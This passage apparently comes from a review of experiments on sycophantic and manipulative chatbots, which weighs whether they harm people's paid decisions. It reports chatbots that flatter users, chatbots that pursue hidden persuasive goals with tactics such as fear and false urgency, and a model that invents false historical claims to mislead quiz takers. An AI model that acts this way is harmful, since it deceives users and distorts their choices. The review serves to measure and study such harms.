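| 15 | 5 | 65 and 35 | 60 and 40 | 60 and 40 | 20 |
| 5 | 0 | 55 and 45 | 55 and 45 | 57.5 and 42.5 | 15 |

The original gap was 20. In the first row it halves, as if the chatbot were unbiased. In the second, the chatbot is more sycophantic than users expect and the gap stays the same, which resembles the result for the more sycophantic version. In general,

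change in the gap = *w* × [2 × (actual shift − expected shift) − original gap]

where *w* is the weight that users give to the advice.

The users in the third row expect no sycophancy, yet they still converge, because the chatbot's shift is small compared with their disagreement. This weakens the argument, because it means convergence is not evidence that people discount flattery. In an earlier version of the paper, Conlon and Schwardmann did not include this explanation and said only that the information in the advice generally outweighed the sycophancy.

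The best evidence for discounting is that people who used AI at least weekly converged more than others (0.26 standard deviations against 0.10), perhaps because they had learned what to expect. But frequent users also found the chats more useful. If they gave the advice more weight, the formula predicts that they would converge more even without discounting.

People's own reports offer little support for the idea that they discount flattery from an AI. According to a news report from Stanford (2026), participants in the study of personal conflicts by Cheng and colleagues rated the sycophantic and non-sycophantic AI as equally objective. But people might correct for a slant without calling it bias. A researcher could test this by paying participants to guess what the same chatbot would tell someone with the opposite leaning. Those who discount flattery should predict different advice from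 what they received.

Conlon and Schwardmann also looked for signs of other mechanisms:

- Extra time to think does not seem to explain the convergence, since longer chats did not produce more of it. Nor did chats in which the AI asked more questions.
- Opposing arguments could have counted for more because users had not already thought of them, but supporting arguments had at least as strong an association with choices.
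- Flattery might make criticism easier to accept. If so, opposing arguments should have worked better alongside more supporting ones, and they did not.
- Obvious flattery could backfire and make people reconsider. In that case the more sycophantic chatbot should have produced more convergence, but it produced less.

Only the last of these tests uses random assignment. The others rely on correlations within conversations, which the participants themselves helped to shape.

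### When convergence is not an improvement

One task shows why a smaller gap can accompany worse decisions. A red bag contains 60% red marbles and a blue bag 40%. The computer is twice as likely to pick the blue bag, and then draws a red marble from whichever bag it picked. The chance that it picked the red bag is

(1/3 × 0.6) / (1/3 × 0.6 + 2/3 × 0.4) ≈ 43%

Here are some invented answers:

| | People leaning towards red | People leaning towards blue | Gap | Average error |
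|---|---|---|---|---|
| No chat | 70% | 40% | 30 points | 15 points |
| After good advice | 55% | 42% | 13 points | 6.5 points |
| After bad advice | 65% | 58% | 7 points | 18.5 points |

The bad advice produces more convergence than the good advice, but it makes the answers worse than no advice. Convergence may also be undesirable when tastes differ. A cautious investor and a bold one who both end up with half their money in the stock fund may each have moved away from what suits them. The measure also doesn't detect any influence that affects both groups equally. If a chatbot talked everyone into putting another $2 into Dana's venture, the gap would stay the same and each person would lose 50 cents on average.

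Harm can be measured directly only where there is a standard for judging one decision worse than another. In the seven tasks that Conlon and Schwardmann classify as objective, the ordinary chatbot reduced the average error by 0.12 standard deviations. The more sycophantic one reduced it by 0.10, or by a non-significant 0.04 after adjustment for differences between people and tasks. The difference between the two chatbots was not significant at the 5% level. Ordinary advice helped, but it remains unclear whether the extra sycophancy made people less accurate.

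Smaller errors do not always mean higher earnings, because only answers close to the correct one earned the bonus. The correct tax bill was $10,500. Suppose one person's estimate improves from $16,000 to $12,000 while another's slips from $10,900 to $11,100. Their average error falls from $2,950 to $1,050, but the second person loses the $3 bonus and the first still doesn't earn it. To express the result as decision harm, the researchers would need to report the share of answers that earned the bonus in each condition.

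They could also calculate harm for some tasks outside the seven. In one, participants could pay 30 cents to vote for a policy worth an extra $2 to them, alongside two computers voting at random. Voting raises the policy's chance of winning from 25% to 75%, which is worth $1 on average, so abstaining lowers a participant's average payoff by 70 cents. Multiplying the change in the share of people who voted by 70 cents would give the harm in money.

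### Short chats about small sums

People worry most about sycophancy in long, emotional conversations about their own lives. These chats lasted under four minutes and concerned unfamiliar problems worth about $3. None was about a quarrel with a partner or friend. The tasks classed as moral were mostly about money for strangers or public policy. In those tasks, the convergence after an ordinary chat was 0.07, not significantly different from zero.

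Conlon and Schwardmann respond to concern about their choice of tasks by pointing out that social scientists have studied many of these decisions for decades, and that the experts predicted divergence in these tasks. This is a good answer to the objection that the result was obvious in advance, but it gives no reason to expect the same result in a quarrel. The researchers accept that sycophancy may have stronger effects in areas tied to people's identity, and they cite work on politics and personal conflict.

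They point out that participants ended 87% of the chats before the time limit, so most people apparently had enough time for the task. Weeks of conversation with the same chatbot could still have a different effect, as the three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues suggests. Three minutes leave little time for the process described in the United Nations University's *The echo chamber in your pocket*, in which each validation leads the user to propose a bolder version of the same idea. In this model, even a perfectly rational user can spiral into a false belief.

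The stakes were also small, and the researchers did not vary them. Larger sums might lead people to check the advice more carefully, which could weaken both its good and bad effects.

### Experiments on attitudes and confidence

Other experiments have found that sycophantic chatbots strengthen people's views, but the outcomes were unpaid. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people on gun control, abortion, immigration and healthcare. In the first, participants discussed gun control with an ordinary, a validating or a disagreeable chatbot, or talked to a chatbot about cats and dogs (Hedrih, 2026, *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*). They rated their agreement with gun control and their certainty before and after the conversation.

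Iyer (2025), in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, reports that the validating chatbot made attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and raised certainty by 4.04 points. The ordinary chatbot did not make attitudes significantly more extreme. Researchers could not have paid participants for accuracy, because an opinion on gun control has no correct answer.

These findings resemble Conlon and Schwardmann's in two ways. In both projects, an ordinary chatbot did not polarize people, but one instructed to side with the user increased the certainty people reported on unpaid questions. Both also suggest that one-sided content was the main influence. Rathje and colleagues found that validation made chats more enjoyable, while selective facts made attitudes more extreme. In the paid tasks, the share of supporting arguments predicted choices better than flattery did. The projects differ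 on whether explicit sycophancy moves people beyond where they would have been without advice, but they also used different topics, prompts and outcomes, so payment may not be the reason.

The number-rule experiment by Batista and Griffiths did have a correct answer, but participants received $1.10 with no reported bonus for finding it. Besides the ordinary chatbot and the random sequences described earlier, it tested three other versions:

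| How the AI chose or presented its examples | Found the rule |
|---|---|
| Random sequences that fit the true rule | 29.5% |
| Sequences that contradicted the participant's guess | 14.1% |
| Enthusiastic praise, with no instructions about sequences | 11.8% |
| Sequences that confirmed the participant's guess | 8.4% |
| Ordinary chatbot | 5.9% |

The ordinary chatbot did much worse in this experiment than in the paid tasks. One likely reason is that participants depended on it for their evidence, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann's participants had a full description of the problem. The experiment had no group that worked without AI, so it does not show whether using the chatbot was worse than working without it. Batista and Griffiths note that the task was abstract and had low stakes.

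Adding payment would be easy. If finding the rule earned $5 and the results stayed the same, the decision harm relative to random sequences would be (0.295 − 0.059) × $5 = $1.18 per person. But participants with $5 at stake might test their guesses more carefully, which would reduce the harm.

Researchers at MIT also plan to study the quality of decisions. LaMontagne describes a project that will adjust the AI's answers using both numerical and verbal sycophancy, and ask people for their initial confidence. The project has not yet produced results on decisions.

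### Paying for decisions in a personal dispute

To bring payment to personal advice, a researcher needs a real disagreement with a small, checkable consequence. Housemates who disagree about who does more of the housework are one possibility. An experiment could work like this:

1. Recruit pairs of housemates who both consent, and screen out anyone who is afraid of the other person or in a serious dispute with them.
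2. Ask each housemate privately what share of the housework they do. This is also a provisional, non-binding claim to the same share of $40. Every group should answer, including the one without a chat, which Maier and colleagues did not ask for a provisional figure in their donation study.
3. Randomly assign each pair to no chat, a neutral chatbot or a sycophantic one. Each housemate talks to the chatbot alone. The neutral version can follow Ibrahim and colleagues, whose neutral AI presented several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing.
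4. Ask for final claims. If the two claims add up to 100% or less, each person gets their share and they split any remainder equally. If they add up to more, neither gets anything.
5. Ask each person for the chance that their housemate claimed more than half, and use a price list with a $20 prize to reward accuracy.
6. Toss a coin to decide whether to pay for the claims or the estimates, so that nobody can use one to insure the other.

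A chatbot that tells each housemate that they do most of the work could lead both to claim too much and lose the money. Suppose claims clash in 20% of pairs after the neutral chat and 35% after the sycophantic one. When the claims count for payment, the decision harm is an average loss of 0.15 × $40 = $6 per pair. Detecting this difference in clash rates with 80% power takes about 135 pairs per group.

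The researcher should count the pair's total earnings, because one person can gain from a high claim if the other asks for little. The paid estimates of the housemate's claim help explain any loss. If people claim more after the sycophantic chat and their estimates become less accurate, the chatbot has probably distorted their view of the housemate. If their estimates are just as accurate, it may only have made them less willing to compromise.

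Payment must not start a new quarrel between the housemates. The researcher can keep the result of the coin toss private, so that housemates who receive nothing cannot tell whether the reason was a clash or an unlucky estimate. The debrief should tell both housemates which chatbot they used and that its praise was not evidence of who does more of the washing-up.

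## Testing whether a manipulative chatbot changes costly behaviour

Researchers study manipulation by giving a chatbot a hidden goal and measuring how far people move towards it. A costly choice can show whether people act on their new view, but few experiments have also had a standard for judging whether that choice was worse.

### A hidden goal, three subjects and three countries

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments, one for each combination of three topics (public policy, finance and health) and three countries (the UK, the US and India), with 10,101 people in total. Participants first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third then read six cards, and the rest had a conversation of at least five turns with Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

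The chatbot had secret instructions to argue for one side. One version had only this goal and was told not to deceive anyone or invent information. The other version was also told to use specific manipulative techniques.

The cards were one-sided too. In the finance experiments, for example, three cards praised one fund and three criticised the other. The comparison therefore shows what a conversation adds to one-sided reading, but not how people would have chosen with balanced information or none.

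After giving their final view, participants faced a choice about money.

| Subject | What the advice was about | What participants could give up |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Whether to support a policy, such as police use of live facial recognition | Any share of a $3 bonus (£3 in the UK, ₹180 in India), as a donation to a campaign group that shared their final view |
| Finance | How to split an imaginary $1,000 between a stable fund and a risky one | Any part of an extra $1 or £1, which they could keep or invest in the split they had chosen |
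| Health | Which of two supplements to take for sleep, digestion or inflammation | 20% to 100% of their bonus, for a trial of the supplement lasting three to seven days |

In India, the instructions put the extra sum to invest at ₹60, although the paper's main description gives ₹180.

None of the campaign groups, funds or supplements existed. The researchers told participants that a "Historical Market Replay" would double, return or halve their investment, but they never ran one. They revealed this in the debrief. Economists' rule against deception would exclude such a design. No charity received anything and no investment rose or fell, so the results are informative only to the extent that participants believed that real money was at stake.

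### Where the money moved

The table shows the share of people who gave up any money, with odds ratios relative to the cards and their 95% confidence intervals.

| | Cards | Chatbot with only a goal | Chatbot told to manipulate | Odds ratio, only a goal | Odds ratio, told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donated | 12.1% | 14.6% | 14.7% | 1.25 (0.98 to 1.58) | 1.25 (0.99 to 1.58) |
| Invested | 52.1% | 59.9% | 62.3% | 1.38 (1.16 to 1.63) | 1.52 (1.28 to 1.81) |
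| Paid for a supplement | 9.7% | 9.9% | 11.0% | 1.02 (0.77 to 1.36) | 1.16 (0.87 to 1.53) |

The odds of investing are the number of people who invested divided by the number who did not. After reading the cards, 531 people invested and 489 did not, which gives odds of 1.09. After talking to the chatbot told to manipulate, 713 invested and 431 did not, which gives odds of 1.65. The odds were 1.52 times as high with the chatbot, but the share of people who invested rose by about a fifth, from 52% to 62%.

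Only the finance results were statistically significant, but the donation result is weak evidence that there was no effect. Donations were 2.6 points more common in the two chatbot groups combined than after the cards, with an interval from about 0.3 to 4.9 points.

Participants could also sign a petition at no cost, and both chatbots significantly increased signing. About 34% signed after the cards, 39% after talking to the chatbot with only a goal and 40% after talking to the one told to manipulate. The odds ratios for signing, 1.25 and 1.34, were close to those for donating, but so few people donated that the same relative effect was harder to detect. The results therefore don't show that the chatbot could get people to sign but not to pay.

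Stated views moved further than money. Among people who started out against the side being promoted, these shares switched to it:

| | Cards | Chatbot with only a goal | Chatbot told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

The sizes of these effects aren't directly comparable, because one measures switching sides and the other measures giving up money. But for the chatbot told to manipulate, the effect on both measures was largest in finance, second largest in policy and smallest in health. The unpaid answers would have correctly shown where it most influenced spending, though three topics are too few to establish a pattern.

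The weak results for health may come from the study's design. The health cards looked like reviews from a focus group, and they changed more minds than the other cards, which left the chatbot less room to do better. Participants also found the health chatbot repetitive and unhelpful, rating the version given only a goal 2.7 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 3.9 in finance and 4.3 in policy. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the model's built-in safeguards on health topics may have made it less engaging. A chatbot without those problems might have more influence on what people take for their health.

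Participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 tests, and they were more likely to give up money in the policy and health experiments. But these tests combined people who had talked to the chatbot with people who had read the cards, so the differences could have arisen without the chatbot. To find out whether the chatbot had more influence in India, researchers would need to compare the gap between the chatbot and card groups across countries.

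### Whether the extra investors were worse off

The finance result is clear evidence of influence, but it may not be evidence of harm. According to the instructions, a $1 investment would become $2 if the chosen strategy gained more than 5%, and 50 cents if it lost more than 5%. Otherwise it would stay at $1. If *g* is the chance of the gain and *d* the chance of the loss, the average profit in dollars is

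*g* − *d*/2

The expected return from investing is positive unless a loss is more than twice as likely as a gain. So investing could easily have been the better choice on average, in which case the chatbot would have improved people's decisions.

The measure, as described, also counts everyone who invested, so the 62.3% would include anyone who rejected the chatbot's advice and backed the other fund. Akbulut and colleagues offer a harmless explanation for the strong finance results, which is that the conversation helped people engage with the technical details.

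A researcher could turn the task into a test of harm by running a real draw with fixed odds. Suppose $1 in the stable fund has a 40% chance of doubling, a 40% chance of staying the same and a 20% chance of halving, so it is worth $1.30 on average. In the risky fund, the chances are 20%, 20% and 60%, so $1 is worth 90 cents on average. The stable fund is more likely to double and less likely to halve, so it is the better choice whatever a person's attitude to risk. If a chatbot promoting the risky fund moved 30 in 100 investors to it from the stable one, the decision harm would be 0.30 × $0.40 = 12 cents per person.

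### Manipulative wording was a poor guide to success

In the policy experiments, Akbulut and colleagues had a language model check each chatbot reply for eight manipulative techniques. These were appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, disparaging another group, casting doubt on the user's sources, casting doubt on the user's perception, false promises, pressure to conform and false urgency. At least one appeared in 30.3% of replies from the chatbot told to manipulate and in 8.8% of replies from the chatbot given only a goal.

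Yet donation rates in the two groups were almost identical, at 14.7% and 14.6%. Participants were randomly assigned, so the comparison is fair, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −3 to +3 percentage points. More than three times as much manipulative wording therefore had no detectable effect on donations, though it could have had a small one. In finance and health, the chatbot told to manipulate was slightly better at getting people to give up money, but neither difference was statistically significant.

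People were less likely to move towards the chatbot's side in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so in conversations where it disparaged a group or cast doubt on the user's sources. These are only correlations, and a chatbot might appeal to fear because the user is already resisting, which would make such appeals look ineffective even if they helped.

The counts are rough. The checking model was about 95% accurate on clear examples, but it agreed with human labels only 57% of the time on a set chosen to include difficult cases.

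The 8.8% is still notable because that chatbot was told not to deceive anyone. In separate conversations where a language model played the participant, 22.3% of replies from the chatbot given only a goal contained a manipulative technique, compared with 1.9% when the chatbot's task was only to help the person decide. Giving a chatbot a side to argue for seems to produce some manipulation even when nobody asks for it.

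These findings show that the size of an effect is a poor test of whether manipulation caused it. The chatbot given only a goal mostly avoided the eight techniques but was about as successful as the one told to use them, so ordinary persuasion may explain much of the rise in investing. A chatbot that frightens people without changing their choices still causes what Akbulut and colleagues call process harm.

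### Use in safety reports on Gemini 3 Pro

Google DeepMind used this method before the full paper appeared. The model card for Gemini 3 Pro and a separate safety report from November 2025 included earlier results. The paper adds counts of manipulative wording and more detail on subjects and countries. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, says the company bases how it tests its models for manipulation on these experiments.

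The company has also added an exploratory "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. King explains that the level is meant to track models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically, in ways that could lead to severe harm. An experiment about a $1 investment involves much lower stakes. It can help show whether a new model has more influence than the last one under the same conditions, but deciding how much influence would be dangerous takes further judgement. Google DeepMind has released the study materials, so outside researchers can run the same test on other models.

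### Real donations to a real charity

The Save the Children experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, described earlier, avoided the problem of invented charities. The AI, Claude Opus 4.6, raised donations by 14.7 percentage points more than professional fundraisers did (95% interval 11.3 to 18.1). The bonus was £1, so the difference was 14.7p per person. More people gave after talking to the AI, and those who donated gave more.

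The 18 fundraisers were a serious benchmark because their firm had raised £824,297 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023. They earned £140 an hour and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI's one strategy was to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

However, the fundraisers had to type, and they might do better in a spoken conversation. In the project's experiments on political attitudes, the AI's lead over coached champion debaters disappeared when Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and message length. They did not repeat that test with donations. The effect also faded with time. When participants received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, the AI group gave only 1.4 points more than the fundraisers' group, with an interval from −2.2 to +5.0.

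The donations were real, so they are stronger evidence of influence than choices about an invented charity would be. But they do not show harm, because there is no correct amount to give. A donor who gives more after learning what the money will do may have good reasons for it.

It would be different if the facts were false, but people in the experiments on political attitudes were poor at noticing false claims. How strongly they felt that their partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate.

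A researcher could measure the harm from false claims by correcting them and letting people revise their donations. Suppose someone gives 60p after a chatbot exaggerates what £1 can buy, then lowers the gift to 35p after learning the true figure. By their own informed judgement, the exaggeration led them to give 25p too much. A control group that heard only accurate claims should get the same chance to revise.

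### Right and wrong answers in a paid quiz

A quiz answer can be clearly wrong, unlike a donation. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave 888 people in the US ten questions, each with two possible answers. Some questions covered general knowledge, some offered one real and one made-up answer, and some asked for short-term forecasts.

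One group of quiz takers worked alone. The others chatted about each question with either another participant or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. The adviser had to argue for either the right or the wrong answer, chosen at random for each question. Quiz takers knew only that the advice "may or may not be helpful". A follow-up with new participants used the Chinese model DeepSeek v3 and replaced the forecasts with questions on finance and conspiracy theories.

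| Adviser | Correct when working alone | Correct when the adviser argued for the right answer | Correct when the adviser argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another participant | 70.2% | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2% | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek v3 (follow-up) | 75.3% | 83.6% | 57.8% |

Claude's misleading advice lowered quiz takers' accuracy by 15.1 percentage points compared with working alone, and by 27.3 points compared with its honest advice. In one chat, it falsely told a quiz taker that Darwin had sailed on HMS Endeavour and that the Beagle was Captain Cook's ship. It claimed to remember this from a history of science class.

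The researchers had told the model that this was a role-playing game and that lying was part of the fun, so the quiz measured how well it could mislead people when asked, but not how often it would do so unasked. The harm was smaller than Greubel and colleagues found when their chatbot promoted the worse fund, though the tasks and models were too different for a close comparison.

Liu and colleagues describe persuasion as directly affecting quiz takers' earnings, but their payment rule makes this effect hard to measure. Everyone received £5, and £10 bonuses went to the 50 most accurate of the 708 quiz takers with an adviser and the 25 most accurate of the 180 who worked alone. A wrong answer therefore lost money only for someone close to winning a bonus. The people with advisers shared £500 in bonuses however good or bad the advice was, an average of about 71p each. Those who worked alone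 averaged £1.39 because there were more prizes per person.

Paying participants a fixed sum for each right answer would solve this. If they earned £1 per right answer and the results were the same, Claude's misleading advice would reduce their earnings by an average of 15p per question, and its honest advice would increase them by 12p.

Because people received both kinds of advice, their overall accuracy hardly changed. If the two kinds were equally common, people with Claude got about 69% right, compared with 70% for those who worked alone. But people with Claude rated their confidence at 78.9 out of 100 on average, compared with 66.5 for those who worked alone. Although these ratings were unpaid, they suggest that the conversations made people more confident without making them more accurate.

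People also became harder to mislead as they answered more questions. On the first question, they followed Claude about 13 points more often than they followed a human adviser, but this gap shrank by about one point with each further question. It shrank because people followed misleading advice less often, while they followed honest advice about as often as before. After people confidently rejected one of Claude's false arguments, they followed its advice 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% otherwise. No such drop occurred with human advisers.

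This exploratory analysis suggests that ten questions with quick, checkable answers gave people a chance to learn. Someone taking advice on a pension might not get that chance for years.

### Large shifts in unpaid preferences

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested manipulation without tying pay to participants' choices. The researchers asked 233 people to imagine being a shopper or someone with an emotional problem. Each scenario had four options, one of which was designed to be best. For the shopper who wanted a fitness tracker, the worse options were a product that might not exist, one that went over budget and one with continuing subscription fees.

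Participants rated each option out of 10, talked to GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated the options again. They received about £8 whatever they chose. The top 10% also got a bonus of about £2, which depended on the quality of their conversation and on finishing on time rather than on their choices.

| Shifted to a harmful option | Neutral chatbot | Chatbot with a hidden goal | Hidden goal plus a list of manipulation tactics |
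|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Emotional problems | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |

The paper's abstract gives 35.8% and 62.3% for the first two shopping figures. The reported effect size matches the figures in the table.

These shifts are large, but the count of harmful ones includes people who moved from one harmful option to another and may have ended up no worse off. For the emotional problems, the best option was the one that research on coping recommends. That standard is reasonable, but it leaves less room for personal circumstances than a shopper's budget does. Nobody had to pay the subscription or live with the choice, so the shifts may overstate what people would do with their own money.

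A paid version of the shopping task could give each participant a small real budget and a fixed reward for choosing a product that meets the shopper's needs. The subscription fees would come out of the participant's earnings.

Giving the chatbot a list of manipulation tactics added nothing detectable to the effect of the hidden goal, and this finding does agree with the experiments on Gemini 3 Pro. In the shopping task, the tactics may even have made the chatbot's ulterior motive more obvious. In their comments, 28.9% of people who talked to the version with tactics mentioned signs of such a motive, compared with 13.2% of those who talked to the version with only the goal.

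### Harm or only influence

| | Akbulut and colleagues | Hackenburg and colleagues | Liu and colleagues | Sabour and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What was at stake | Up to $3 to donate, $1 to invest, or a bonus to swap for a supplement | A £1 bonus | £10 prizes for the best scores | Nothing that depended on the choice |
| Was the payment real? | No, the charities, funds and supplements were invented | Yes | Yes, but only for top scorers | Only a flat fee and a bonus unrelated to the choice |
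| Baseline | One-sided cards | A chat about something else | No adviser | A neutral chatbot |
| Human benchmark | None | Professional fundraisers | Participants with a bonus for persuading | None |
| Main result | Investing rose by 8 to 10 points, with no significant change in donations or supplement purchases | Donations rose by 21.3 points, 14.7 more than with fundraisers | Accuracy fell by 15.1 points after Claude's misleading advice and rose by 12.2 after its honest advice | Harmful shifts in shopping rose from 28% to about 60% |
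| Model tested | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3 | GPT-4o |
| What it measures | Influence | Influence | Harm to accuracy | Harm to imaginary decisions, as the researchers define it |

The quiz provides the best evidence of harm among these experiments, because a wrong answer is worse whatever the participant's tastes. However, its prize structure prevents a good estimate of the loss in money. The Save the Children experiment has the most convincing payment but no standard for judging whether a decision is worse. The shopping scenarios have such a standard, but participants' choices did not affect what they were paid.

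The effect sizes in the table can't be ranked because each experiment used a different baseline. The 10-point rise in investing, for instance, is measured against people who had read one-sided cards, not people who had no advice.
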